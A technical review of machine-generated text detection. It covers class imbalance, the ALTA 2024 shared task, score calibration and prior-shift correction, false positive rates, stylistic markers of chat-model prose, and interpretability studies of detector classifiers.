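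Classes that are balanced overall can still be unbalanced among short texts. In the Kazakh corpus of *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, 18.5% of the machine texts and 0.5% of the human ones had fewer than 120 words. With equal numbers of machine and human texts overall, 97% of the short ones would be machine-written, so a classifier can learn to treat shortness as evidence of machine writing. This helps explain why a detector trained on the corpus flagged about a quarter of 50-word human excerpts as machine-written. The share rose to 82.2% after the training data was expanded with output from two Kazakh-built models, one of which wrote especially short texts.

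### The ALTA 2024 shared task

In 2024, the yearly contest of the Australasian Language Technology Association (ALTA) asked for systems that find the sentences written by GPT-3.5-turbo in hybrid articles. According to *Overview of the 2024 ALTA Shared Task* (Mollá, Xu and colleagues, 2024), most of the training set consists of Zeng and colleagues' school essays, which the contest labels "academic". The organisers added 3,000 news articles of 100 to 300 tokens and had GPT-3.5-turbo replace blocks of sentences in them. Some articles switch between human and machine text once and others twice.

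| Data | Documents | Human-written sentences | Machine-written sentences | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, academic | 14,576 | 67,647 | 132,002 | 66.1% |
| Training, news | 1,500 | 4,574 | 8,571 | 65.2% |
| Development test, news | 500 | 1,624 | 2,640 | 61.9% |
| Final test, news | 1,000 | 3,310 | 5,342 | 61.7% |

The training set has 199,649 academic and 13,145 news sentences, but the final test contains only news. A system that labelled every test sentence machine-written would have an accuracy of 61.7%. For this reason, the organisers ranked the teams by Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance agreement:

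$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the accuracy and $p_e$ is the accuracy expected if the system kept its total for each label but assigned the labels at random. If $m$ is the share of machine-written sentences and $q$ the share that the system flags, then $p_e = mq + (1-m)(1-q)$. A system that labels every sentence machine-written has $q = 1$, so $p_e$ is 0.617, the same as $p_o$, and kappa is 0. The winning system had an accuracy of 0.972 and flagged about as many sentences as were machine-written, so $p_e$ was about 0.53 and kappa was 0.445/0.472, or 0.94.

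| System | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dima (Galat) | 0.942 | 0.972 |
| SamNLP | 0.925 | 0.964 |
| BERT with neighbouring sentences (organisers) | 0.846 | 0.929 |
| Adventure Seeker | 0.818 | 0.916 |
| ADSN | 0.696 | 0.855 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies (organisers) | 0.567 | 0.797 |
| Random guessing | 0.001 | 0.497 |

In *Advancing LLM detection in the ALTA 2024 Shared Task*, Galat (2024) first tested which training data to use. A simple classifier based on sequences of up to five words had a kappa of 0.64 when he trained it on everything, 0.70 when he cut the number of essays to match the number of news articles, and 0.72 when he used only news. The scores varied by about 0.03 between 100 random splits, so the last two are hardly different. Discarding 94% of the training sentences did not lower the score. About two-thirds of the sentences were machine-written in both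 kinds of text, so the improvement probably came from matching the genre of the test data rather than from a better class balance.

For the contest, Galat fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, using a compressed version that fits on one graphics processor and three passes through the data. The model saw one sentence at a time, yet it beat the organisers' BERT, which also received the sentence on either side. Galat then had an untuned copy of the same Llama model rewrite the machine-written sentences in his validation set up to twice, and kappa never fell below 0.89. He concludes that word order matters more than particular words. Another explanation is that a sentence rewritten by a chat model still resembles chat-model prose. He didn't test rewriting by people.

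*Simple models are all you need* (Thomas, Hoang and Mitchell, 2024), by the ADSN team, uses a weighted vote of five methods light enough to run on a desktop computer. The best method finds the longest runs of characters that a sentence shares with the human and the machine-written training sentences, and chooses the class with the longer matches. Alone it had a kappa of 0.67 on the development test. Another method compares how often common words occur. Its accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for always answering "machine", and its kappa was only 0.27.

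### How rebalancing changes the false positive rate

A classifier learns the training ratio along with the wording. Let $\lambda$ be how many times as likely a model is to write a given sentence as a person is, and let $\pi_0$ be the training ratio. If the classifier fits its training data well, its score $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \lambda \cdot \frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}$$

In ALTA's training data, the last factor is 1.95. A sentence with $\lambda = 0.6$ is more typical of human writing, but it scores 0.54, so a detector with the usual threshold of 0.5 flags it. With equal classes, it would score 0.375. Balancing ALTA's classes should therefore reduce both false positives and recall. If most of the training sentences were human-written, balancing would increase both.

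Builders can balance the classes by undersampling, or discarding examples of the larger class. *CEAID* (2025), a benchmark of Central European languages, cuts every combination of class and genre to 986 training texts per language. In ALTA's data, undersampling would discard 68,352 machine-written sentences. Oversampling repeats examples of the smaller class, which keeps all the data, but the classifier may memorise the repeated sentences. *Ustnlp16 at SemEval-2025 Task 9* (2025), a contest entry that used BERT and RoBERTa, repeats examples only until the smaller class reaches a chosen percentage of the largest one.

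Class weights balance the classes without copying sentences, by multiplying the loss on each sentence. For ALTA, a weight of 1.47 on each human-written sentence and 0.76 on each machine-written one would give both classes equal influence. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compares several methods, including a loss that computes the errors of each class separately, which also keeps the larger class from dominating.

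For very rare classes, weights of this kind can become extreme. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) had 225 examples of the largest class for each example of the smallest, and used the milder weight

$$w_c = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{n_c}}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$ and $\beta$ is 0.9995. For classes of 100 and 22,500 examples, the smaller class gets about 20 times the weight of the larger one, not 225 times. The weight hardly changes once a class has more than about 10,000 examples. On ALTA's 72,221 human-written and 140,573 machine-written sentences, the two weights would be equal and the method would do nothing.

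In theory, changing the decision threshold gives the same result as balancing the classes, without retraining. A threshold of 0.66 on a classifier trained with ALTA's class ratio would flag the same sentences as a threshold of 0.5 on one trained with balanced classes. Real classifiers only approximate this, but reweighting still mostly moves the threshold and adds no information about how people write.

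Focal loss works differently. It reduces the loss on examples that the classifier already gets right:

$$\mathrm{FL} = -\alpha (1-p_t)^{\gamma} \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, $\alpha$ is a weight, and $\gamma$ controls how much the loss shrinks for easy examples. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, the loss on a sentence with $p_t = 0.9$ drops from 0.105 to 0.001, while the loss on one with $p_t = 0.2$ drops only from 1.61 to 1.03. It then takes about 1,000 of the easier sentences to match the loss on one of the harder ones, up from about 15. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) uses this loss to predict rare events in databases, where language models had high accuracy but a poor AUROC.

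Focal loss has no predictable effect on the false positive rate unless $\alpha$ differs between the classes, because it treats difficult human and machine-written sentences alike. It also distorts the scores, so they are no longer probabilities. If a model wrote 90% of the copies of some sentence, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest at a score of 0.9, but focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest at about 0.69.

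Macko, Moro and Srba (2025), in *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, added new human texts to their training sets until the classes were nearly equal. Their news and social media collections, in 22 languages, contain text from seven generators, and the test sets have about seven machine texts for every human one. They also added 120,090 machine texts to the training sets that software had disguised by paraphrasing, translating back and forth, or changing words to fool detectors. They oversampled the human class to correct the remaining imbalance, and used a weighted loss for the larger models.

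The table compares two versions of mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on whole texts. The baseline was trained without the extra texts. MIX and SemEval are collections from other sources, with many unfamiliar generators and subjects.

| Test data | Human texts flagged, baseline | Human texts flagged, new version | Machine texts missed, baseline | Machine texts missed, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
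| News | 1.8% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Social media | 3.0% | 4.3% | 16.9% | 13.0% |
| MIX | 40.2% | 29.6% | 52.0% | 48.9% |
| SemEval | 37.5% | 13.3% | 7.6% | 25.6% |

On unfamiliar data, the new version flagged far fewer human texts as machine-written, though on SemEval it also missed over three times as many machine texts. Its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.67 on MIX and from 0.83 to 0.87 on SemEval, so the improvement didn't come only from a shifted threshold. The experiment can't separate the effect of better balance from that of the disguised texts and additional languages.

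For each detector, Macko and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best average macro-F1 over these four test sets, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. The thresholds were 0.999 for the baseline and 0.970 for the new version. If the baseline's training data had seven machine texts for every human one, as the test sets do, the imbalance alone would justify a threshold of only 0.875, so the baseline was also far too confident.

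### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

The same equation shows how to adapt a classifier's scores when the prevalence differs from the training ratio. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this situation prior probability shift: the shares of the classes change, but the sentences within each class stay the same. In that case $\lambda$ doesn't change. Dividing the odds by the old ratio and multiplying them by the new one gives

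$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence and $p'$ the corrected score. Solving for $p'$ gives

$$p' = \frac{p\,\pi\,(1-\pi_0)}{p\,\pi\,(1-\pi_0) + (1-p)(1-\pi)\,\pi_0}$$

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of human-written and machine-written sentences gives a sentence a score of 0.90, and 5% of the sentences in the teacher's class are machine-written. Correcting for the 5% rate divides the odds of 9 to 1 by 19, to 0.47. The corrected score is 0.32, so the sentence is probably human-written. If the classifier had been trained with ALTA's ratio, the corrected score would be 0.20. With equal training numbers, the original score must exceed 0.95 before the sentence is more likely machine-written than not, and must reach 0.994 for a corrected score of 0.9.

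Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker note in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that medical studies comparing patients with healthy people often include a far higher proportion of patients than the general population. A classifier trained on them therefore overestimates the risk for an ordinary person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the opposite example of a disease outbreak, when the same symptoms should lead to a diagnosis more often.

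The teacher, however, needs to know the prevalence. She can estimate it from the share of sentences flagged:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{r - f}$$

where $f$ is the false positive rate and $r$ the recall. If a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 4% flags 50 of the 600 sentences, the estimate is (0.083 − 0.04)/0.86, or 5%. The estimate is fragile at low prevalence. If the false positive rate on her students' writing is really 2%, the same 50 flags imply a prevalence of 7%, and if it is 6%, they imply 3%.

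Even a correct prevalence is an average over all 30 students. Twenty of them pasted nothing, so every flag in their essays is wrong. The correction doesn't take the rest of the essay into account, so it treats their sentences the same as those of the other ten.

### Calibrated scores

The correction also assumes that the original score is a calibrated probability, so that, for example, 80% of the sentences scored 0.8 are machine-written. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating before their scores are used to estimate prevalence.

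A simple way to calibrate a classifier is to sort validation sentences into bins by score and replace each score with the share of machine-written sentences in its bin. If 1,000 validation sentences have scores near 0.90 but only 700 of them are machine-written, their calibrated score is 0.70. Correcting for a prevalence of 5% lowers this to 0.11, compared with 0.32 for the raw score.

Calibration holds only for the class ratio of the validation data. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) demonstrates this with simulated data whose true probabilities are known. A perfectly calibrated classifier became miscalibrated when the class shares changed. Correcting for the new shares restored almost perfect calibration, even when those shares were estimated. The builder can therefore calibrate on a convenient mix of human and machine sentences and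 correct for the actual shares afterwards, as long as the kinds of sentences within each class stay the same. New generators break this condition, and so do writers whose style was missing from the validation data.

### How many flags are right

Someone who only sees whether a sentence is flagged can calculate how far to trust the flag. With the same recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of flags that are right is

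$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the class with 30 machine-written sentences, a detector with 90% recall flags 27 of them. At a false positive rate of 4%, it also flags about 23 of the 570 human-written ones. So only 27 of about 50 flags, or 54%, are correct. The next table shows the same detector at other prevalences.

| Share of machine-written sentences | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy | Kappa |
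|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 54% | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 85% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 96% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 61.7% (ALTA's final test) | 97% | 0.92 | 0.84 |

With ALTA's test ratio, this detector would perform about as well as the organisers' BERT, and 97% of its flags would be correct. Mollá and colleagues chose kappa because it handles unbalanced classes. Kappa does expose a system that always gives the same answer, but it depends on the test ratio, so kappas from tests with different ratios aren't comparable. Accuracy is even less helpful because it is highest at the ratios where the flags are least reliable.

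When machine-written sentences are rare, lowering the false positive rate increases the share of correct flags more than raising recall does. At a prevalence of 5%, raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase that share only from 54% to 57%. Keeping recall at 90% and lowering the false positive rate to about 0.5% would increase it to 90%.

*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* makes the same calculation for whole Kazakh passages, assuming 5% are machine-written. Only 6.9% of the flags from Fakespot, a public detector trained on English, would be right, barely above the 5% base rate. Of the flags from the paper's own detector, 82.9% would be right, because its false positive rate is 0.9%. If that rate were 2.7%, the upper end of its confidence interval, only 62% would be right.

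### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the class ratio, so a user can calculate precision from them and the share of machine-written text in her own data. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate and report the recall. *CEAID* sets the threshold so that the false positive rate on the test data is 5%. This shows how well the detector ranks texts, but a user has no labelled test data and must set the threshold in advance on other human text.

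In the Kazakh experiments, the fine-tuned mDeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.998, yet at the default threshold of 0.5 it wrongly flagged 76 of every 1,000 human passages. Setting the threshold to flag 1% of 391 other human passages reduced this to 8 per 1,000. Recall barely changed for familiar generators, at 98.8%, but fell from 94.8% to 83.5% for unfamiliar ones.

A threshold set on 391 passages depends on the four or so with the highest scores. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* calculates that the true false positive rate of such a threshold could be between 0.4% and 2.6%. Classifiers trained from different random starting points also varied widely at this threshold, catching between 32% and 99.7% of the machine texts from familiar generators in one set-up. The paper therefore averages the scores of three models.

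Conformal prediction guarantees that the average false positive rate stays at or below a chosen level, provided that new human sentences come from the same source as the human sentences used for calibration. To test a sentence, the detector counts how many of $n$ calibration sentences score at least as high. If the count is $k$, it flags the sentence only when $(k+1)/(n+1)$ is at most the chosen rate. With 999 calibration sentences and a rate of 1%, it flags a sentence if no more than nine of them score at least as high. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration sentences, since with fewer the detector could never flag anything.

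*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) applies this method with separate thresholds for different text lengths, and its results depended on the width of the length ranges. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) tested this method and 17 other detectors on RAID, a benchmark of whole documents, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It set each threshold on 3,000 human documents, so only about three of them could score above it. Binoculars caught 75.5% of unedited machine texts but 41.3% of a mixture that included deliberately altered ones. Cleaning up disguised characters raised its detection rate on the mixture to 50.5%, and adding separate thresholds by length then lowered it to 46.7%. A fine-tuned DeBERTa caught 82.8%, the most of any detector.

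Cui and colleagues also checked the false positive rate in each of eight kinds of text, from recipes to news, using 7,521 other human documents. They required an upper confidence limit of at most 1% for every kind. DeBERTa flagged seven documents, close to the intended 0.1%, but failed because its limit for reviews was 1.2%. With only 521 human reviews, two false positives are enough to produce that limit. The failure therefore reflects the shortage of reviews more than DeBERTa's performance. Fast-DetectGPT also failed, but it had flagged 21 human documents, almost three times the intended rate.

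A low average false positive rate can hide much higher rates for some writers. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* found that its own detector, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human passages, flagged 3.3% of those without digits and 0.5% of those with digits. *Beyond speculation* (2025) used two detectors to measure machine-written text in online disinformation. It ignored one detector's confident flags in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian because that detector's false positive rate exceeded 10% in those languages.

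## What a fine-tuned classifier picks up on

A fine-tuned classifier gives a sentence a score but no reasons, so researchers have to find out separately what the score depends on. Corpus studies measure how the writing of chat models differs from that of people, which shows what a classifier could use. Interpretability studies examine a trained classifier to find out what it does use. The two don't always match, because a classifier may rely on something a linguist would be unlikely to measure, like the stray spaces in HC3, or ignore a real difference that it doesn't need to separate its training data.

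### How chat models and people differ

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave the first 500 or so words of each to GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared each continuation with the human author's next 500 words, so the texts being compared had nearly the same subject and genre. The table shows five of the 66 features of vocabulary, grammar and rhetoric they counted.

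| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "The dog ran off, scattering the birds." | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That prices rose surprised nobody." | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "pollution and deforestation" | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | "The window was broken." | about half |

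A ratio means little unless we know how much human texts vary among themselves. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore scales the gap between a model's passage and a human one by the usual gap between two consecutive passages from the same human text. Reinhart and colleagues found a difference in participial clauses that is large by this kind of standard, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.38, where 0.8 counts as large.

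A single sentence often lacks the feature a classifier relies on. If people put a participial clause in 5% of their sentences and GPT-4o in 26.5%, a classifier trained on equal numbers of sentences from each should, from this feature alone, score a sentence with such a clause at 0.84. But almost three-quarters of GPT-4o's sentences have no such clause, and those would score 0.44, too close to 0.5 to be much evidence.

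**Word choice** produces the most extreme ratios. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors and "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its texts, 155 times as often. To find such words in science, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. It then looked for words that GPT-3.5 overused, that had surged in published abstracts by 2024, and whose surge had no other obvious cause. The last condition is necessary because words also surge for reasons unrelated to language models. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) found that "mitogenome" jumped in 2016, mostly because of a single journal, *Mitochondrial DNA*.

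These words are still rare. In the papers that *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined, 20 words favoured by chat models made up 0.24% of abstract text in 2015 and 0.55% in 2025. At the 2025 rate, about 13% of 25-word sentences would contain one of them, compared with 6% at the 2015 rate. The 2025 abstracts mix human and machine writing, so the share in pure chat-model text is presumably higher.

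**Function words and syntax** change too. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that "hence" and "thus" have become rarer in AI and statistics papers than earlier trends predicted, with no clear drop in biology or medicine. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a language model had 50% fewer pronouns, 33% more adjectives and 14% more nouns than essays people wrote alone. Models cut 31% to 56% of the pronouns even when they made only minimal edits. But such average differences may separate individual texts poorly. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a regression on vocabulary and syntax distinguished human from machine-written scientific text with an AUROC of only 0.65.

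**Punctuation and format** can change quickly. Pew Research Center sampled 490,000 English-language webpages and found that em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026, and Oxford commas from 34 to 56. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. Astra's text would mislead a classifier that had learned to treat the em dash as a sign of machine writing.

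**Predictability** shows up partly as repetition. In the larger collections that *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared, models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times and people 870 times. A fine-tuned classifier doesn't compute perplexity, but it can learn phrases like this. Other detectors do score each token, and Wu, Cheung and colleagues found in *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) that the scores of neighbouring tokens differ most at the start of a text. A single sentence may be too short to get past that early part.

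**Length** depends heavily on the prompt. ChatGPT writes longer reviews than people do unless the prompt sets a word count, but in Zeng and colleagues' essays, pupils and ChatGPT wrote sentences of about the same length. **Topic** partly correlates with authorship, though it ought to be irrelevant. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* found more dates in human text, because models cite less and often delete references when they revise. A classifier could therefore learn to treat a year in brackets as a sign of a human author.

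### Shortcuts and narrow habits

A shortcut is a feature that separates the classes in the training data only because of how the builders put the data together. It would disappear if they collected the data again from the same people and the same generator, but with different source files, prompts and cleaning code. HC3's stray spaces are an example. GPT-4o's use of "tapestry" would probably remain, so it is a real feature of that model's writing, though a classifier can't rely on it to detect other models. Finding a shortcut in a corpus doesn't prove that a classifier has learned it. The classifier's score must also change when that feature alone is changed.

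*Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to prompts. It divides a model's input into a task $t$, an extra instruction $a$ such as "Answer friendly", and the particular content $x$. Dataset builders often vary only $x$, for example by asking thousands of questions in the same way, so any feature that $t$ and $a$ add to every answer looks like a property of machine writing. Such a feature counts as a shortcut, even though the model wrote it, because it would disappear with other prompts.

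A model's real habits can also be specific to a genre. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports on a preprint about sentences that deny one thing in order to assert a more impressive one, such as a claim that a course is not a course but "a journey of transformation". Models overuse this figure in some genres and underuse it in others. A classifier trained on genres where models overuse it would wrongly treat it as a sign of machine writing in genres where they underuse it.

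#### A worked example with sentence length

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 machine-written sentences, all under 20 words, and 1,000 human-written sentences, all 20 words or longer. A classifier that learned only to label sentences under 20 words as machine-written would score 1 on accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC, even on test sentences held out from the same corpus.

Running the length rule as a baseline reveals the flaw in the corpus, but it doesn't show whether a given classifier depends on length. To test that, the builder also needs short human sentences and long machine-written ones. The table gives invented results for a classifier on 100 sentences of each kind.

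| Test sentences | Length rule, correct | Classifier, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short, machine-written | 100 | 99 |
| Long, human-written | 100 | 98 |
| Short, human-written | 0 | 20 |
| Long, machine-written | 0 | 25 |

On the first two rows, which resemble the training data, the classifier's accuracy is 98.5%. Over all four rows it is 60.5%, compared with 50% for the length rule. Some errors on short sentences are unavoidable because they contain little evidence, but long machine-written sentences should be easier to recognise. The classifier misses 75 of those in the last row, so it must have learned to treat length as a sign of a human author.

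In real corpora, the lengths of human and machine-written sentences overlap. If machine-written sentences average 18 words and human ones 24, both with a standard deviation of 8 and a roughly normal distribution, the best rule based on length alone is right 65% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.70. That is too low to attract attention, but a classifier can still combine length with other clues.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods*, found that classifiers of whole reviews can pick up on length. They trained one classifier on ChatGPT reviews written without a word limit, which were much longer than human ones, and another on reviews written to a set length. The first tended to label short ChatGPT reviews as human, a mistake the second largely avoided.

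They explain the result with a simple geometric model. Each text is a point with two coordinates: $x_1$ measures a genuine sign of ChatGPT, and $x_2$ measures something irrelevant, such as length. Human texts are scattered around (0, 0). If the training examples from ChatGPT are scattered equally widely around a centre $\theta$, the best classifier flags a text when

$$\theta \cdot x > \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{2}$$

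Suppose the ChatGPT examples are centred on (2, 6), so they differ from human text mostly in the irrelevant direction. The classifier then flags a text if $2x_1 + 6x_2 > 20$. A ChatGPT text at (2, 0), with the genuine sign but an ordinary length, scores only 4 and is not flagged. If the training examples are instead centred on (2, 1), the condition is $2x_1 + x_2 > 2.5$, and the classifier flags the same text. Machine text is therefore better for training when it closely resembles human text in every irrelevant respect, which is also why Pangram uses mirrors.

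### Looking inside a trained classifier

*GPT-Sentinel* (2023) was an early attempt to find out what a ChatGPT detector's output depends on, using methods developed for neural networks before 2022. Its data consists of 29,395 web pages and versions of them rephrased by GPT-3.5-turbo. One of its two classifiers adds a small network to RoBERTa, whose weights don't change in training. The other is T5, a language model, fine-tuned to output the word "positive" for machine-written text. On cleaned test data, the first reached 94% accuracy and the second 98%.

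#### Token attribution

Token attribution estimates how much each token contributes to a classifier's verdict. *GPT-Sentinel* calculated the loss as if each text were human-written, then the gradient for each token, which measures how fast the loss changes as that token's vector changes. It treated tokens with large gradients as typical of GPT and shaded them darker. In its example, an article about the iPad, the classifier gave the original a 0.998 probability of being human-written and the rephrased version a 1.000 probability of being machine-written.

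The shading is harder to interpret than it looks because the slope of the loss, $p - y$, multiplies the gradient of every token. When the text is assumed to be human, this slope equals $p$, which is 0.002 for the original article and 1.000 for the rephrased one. Unless the software rescales the shading for each text, the original's tokens will look human mainly because the classifier has already judged the text to be human.

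*GPT-Sentinel* calls its method integrated gradients, but it describes an ordinary gradient. Integrated gradients start from a neutral input $x'$, such as a blank text, and add up the gradients on the way to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the classifier's score and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the blank text) to 1 (the real text). Suppose a sentence contains two telltale words and either is enough for the maximum score, so that $F = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, with $x_i = 1$ if the word is present. When both are present, the ordinary gradient of each is zero, because a small change to one word leaves the score at 1. This would suggest that neither word mattered. Integrated gradients give each word 0.5, because the score rises as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 0.5.

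Neither method explains why a token counts. A dark "tapestry" might reflect the word itself, its position, or the grammar around it.

#### Removing a feature and testing again

A more direct method is to change one feature of the text and run the classifier again. *GPT-Sentinel* trained its classifiers on text with plain quotation marks and no extra line breaks, then tested them on pages cleaned the same way and on the original versions of those pages. The RoBERTa version wrongly flagged 9.0% of the cleaned human pages and 21.6% of the originals, so formatting alone changed its verdict on at least one human page in eight. For the T5 version, the rate rose only from 2.8% to 3.5%. Both classifiers were trained on the same data, so we can't predict a classifier's sensitivity to formatting from its training data alone.

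#### Probing the hidden layers

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors inside a frozen network. If the probe can predict a property from the vectors, they contain information about that property, although the network may not use it.

Xu, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect ChatGPT text of one kind, such as essays, then froze it and trained only a new final layer on five human and five ChatGPT texts of another kind. A detector trained on essays had an F1 of 0.771 on answers to questions, and the new layer raised it to 0.849. A RoBERTa without any detection training reached only 0.697 with the same ten examples. The detection training had therefore produced features that also work on other kinds of text, though the original final layer did not use them well. But the new layer lowered the F1 of a detector trained on news from 0.819 to 0.772 on the same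 answers.

*GPT-Sentinel* examined its classifier more informally. It reduced the hidden vectors to two dimensions, found separate clusters for human and rephrased text, and looked at four texts far from the centre. One was a car advertisement with very short paragraphs and another was a sports article with long ones, which suggested that the classifier had learned to measure paragraph length. Four texts are too few to establish this, but it is plausible because the cleaned data still contained paragraph breaks.

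#### Sparse autoencoders

Individual numbers in a hidden vector rarely have a clear meaning, because a network packs many properties into the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to unpack them. It converts the vector $x$ into a much longer list of features $h$, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs $x$ from that list:

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

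Here $\sigma$ typically sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the sum of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to describe what those texts have in common.

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model with no detection training. They used single features as detectors by setting a threshold on each. Two features from the 16th layer worked across many subjects and recent generators but did worse than chance on text from older models such as Flan and T0. They describe one as marking excessive complexity and the other as marking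 assertive claims, but a public database of the same features links the first to mathematical expressions and the second to diabetes. A feature can therefore be a good detector even when its meaning is uncertain. Two other features, which respond to text from particular model families, were very sensitive to sentence length.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B as a detector and trained autoencoders on its hidden layers. A language model wrote a short description of each feature the autoencoders learned, and a second step checked whether the description predicted where the feature was active. The researchers used the features to detect machine-written peer reviews of machine-learning papers. The table shows some features that strongly affected the score.

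| Feature | Points to | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colon after a bold section heading | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | a person | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" to express an opinion | a person | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| Closing bracket followed by a full stop | a person | 45,779 | 30 |

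Double colons after headings are nearly perfect evidence in this collection, but it isn't clear from the counts whether they come from GPT-4o or from the prompt that requested the reviews. A simple classifier using 930 grammar and punctuation features also had an F1 of at least 0.99, so the reviews are easy to classify with or without a neural network. Some researchers recommend removing every formatting feature. Dugan and colleagues disagree, because a formatting quirk that a model produces in all contexts is real evidence. The dispute matters less for single sentences, because splitting a review into sentences removes most of its headings and lists. The words "thorough" and "seems" remain.

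To check the descriptions, they had a language model paraphrase 500 human-written and 500 machine-written texts from each of two collections, removing one described feature at a time. Removing features they had rated as more important tended to change the score more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.81 for the peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for COLING, a contest collection with text from 41 language models. The correlation is imperfect partly because paraphrasing also changes other features. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions matched their feature almost exactly, and the rest were too broad, covering cases in which the feature was inactive.

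Their comparison on COLING shows what fine-tuning adds. The first column gives F1 on texts like those in the training data, and the second gives F1 on the contest's separate test set.

| Detector | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and punctuation features | 0.779 | 0.720 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.980 | 0.752 |
| Autoencoder features from the fine-tuned Gemma | 0.975 | 0.761 |
| Autoencoder features from the original Gemma | 0.914 | 0.889 |

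The fine-tuned detector scored about 7 points higher on familiar data than a simple classifier trained on the original model's existing features, but about 14 points lower on new data. Much of what the fine-tuned detector learned was therefore specific to its training collection. Some of the original model's features were shortcuts too, since the most important included ones that detect HTML code and the standard text of software licences.

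### Machine writing, one model or one prompt

A classifier trained on one model's answers to one prompt may learn features of machine writing in general, of that model, or of that prompt. Changing the model and the prompt separately in the test can show which kind it learned. The table shows the recall to expect if it learned only one kind.

| Test text | General machine style | One model's habits | One prompt's effects |
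|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | high | high | high |
| Same model, new prompt | high | high | low |
| New model, same prompt | high | low | often high |
| New model, new prompt | high | low | low |

A test that changes both the generating model and how the texts were produced can't distinguish the last two columns. For example, the T5 version of *GPT-Sentinel* missed 96.7% of GPT-2's texts, but it had trained on another model's paraphrases, and GPT-2's texts were generated freely.

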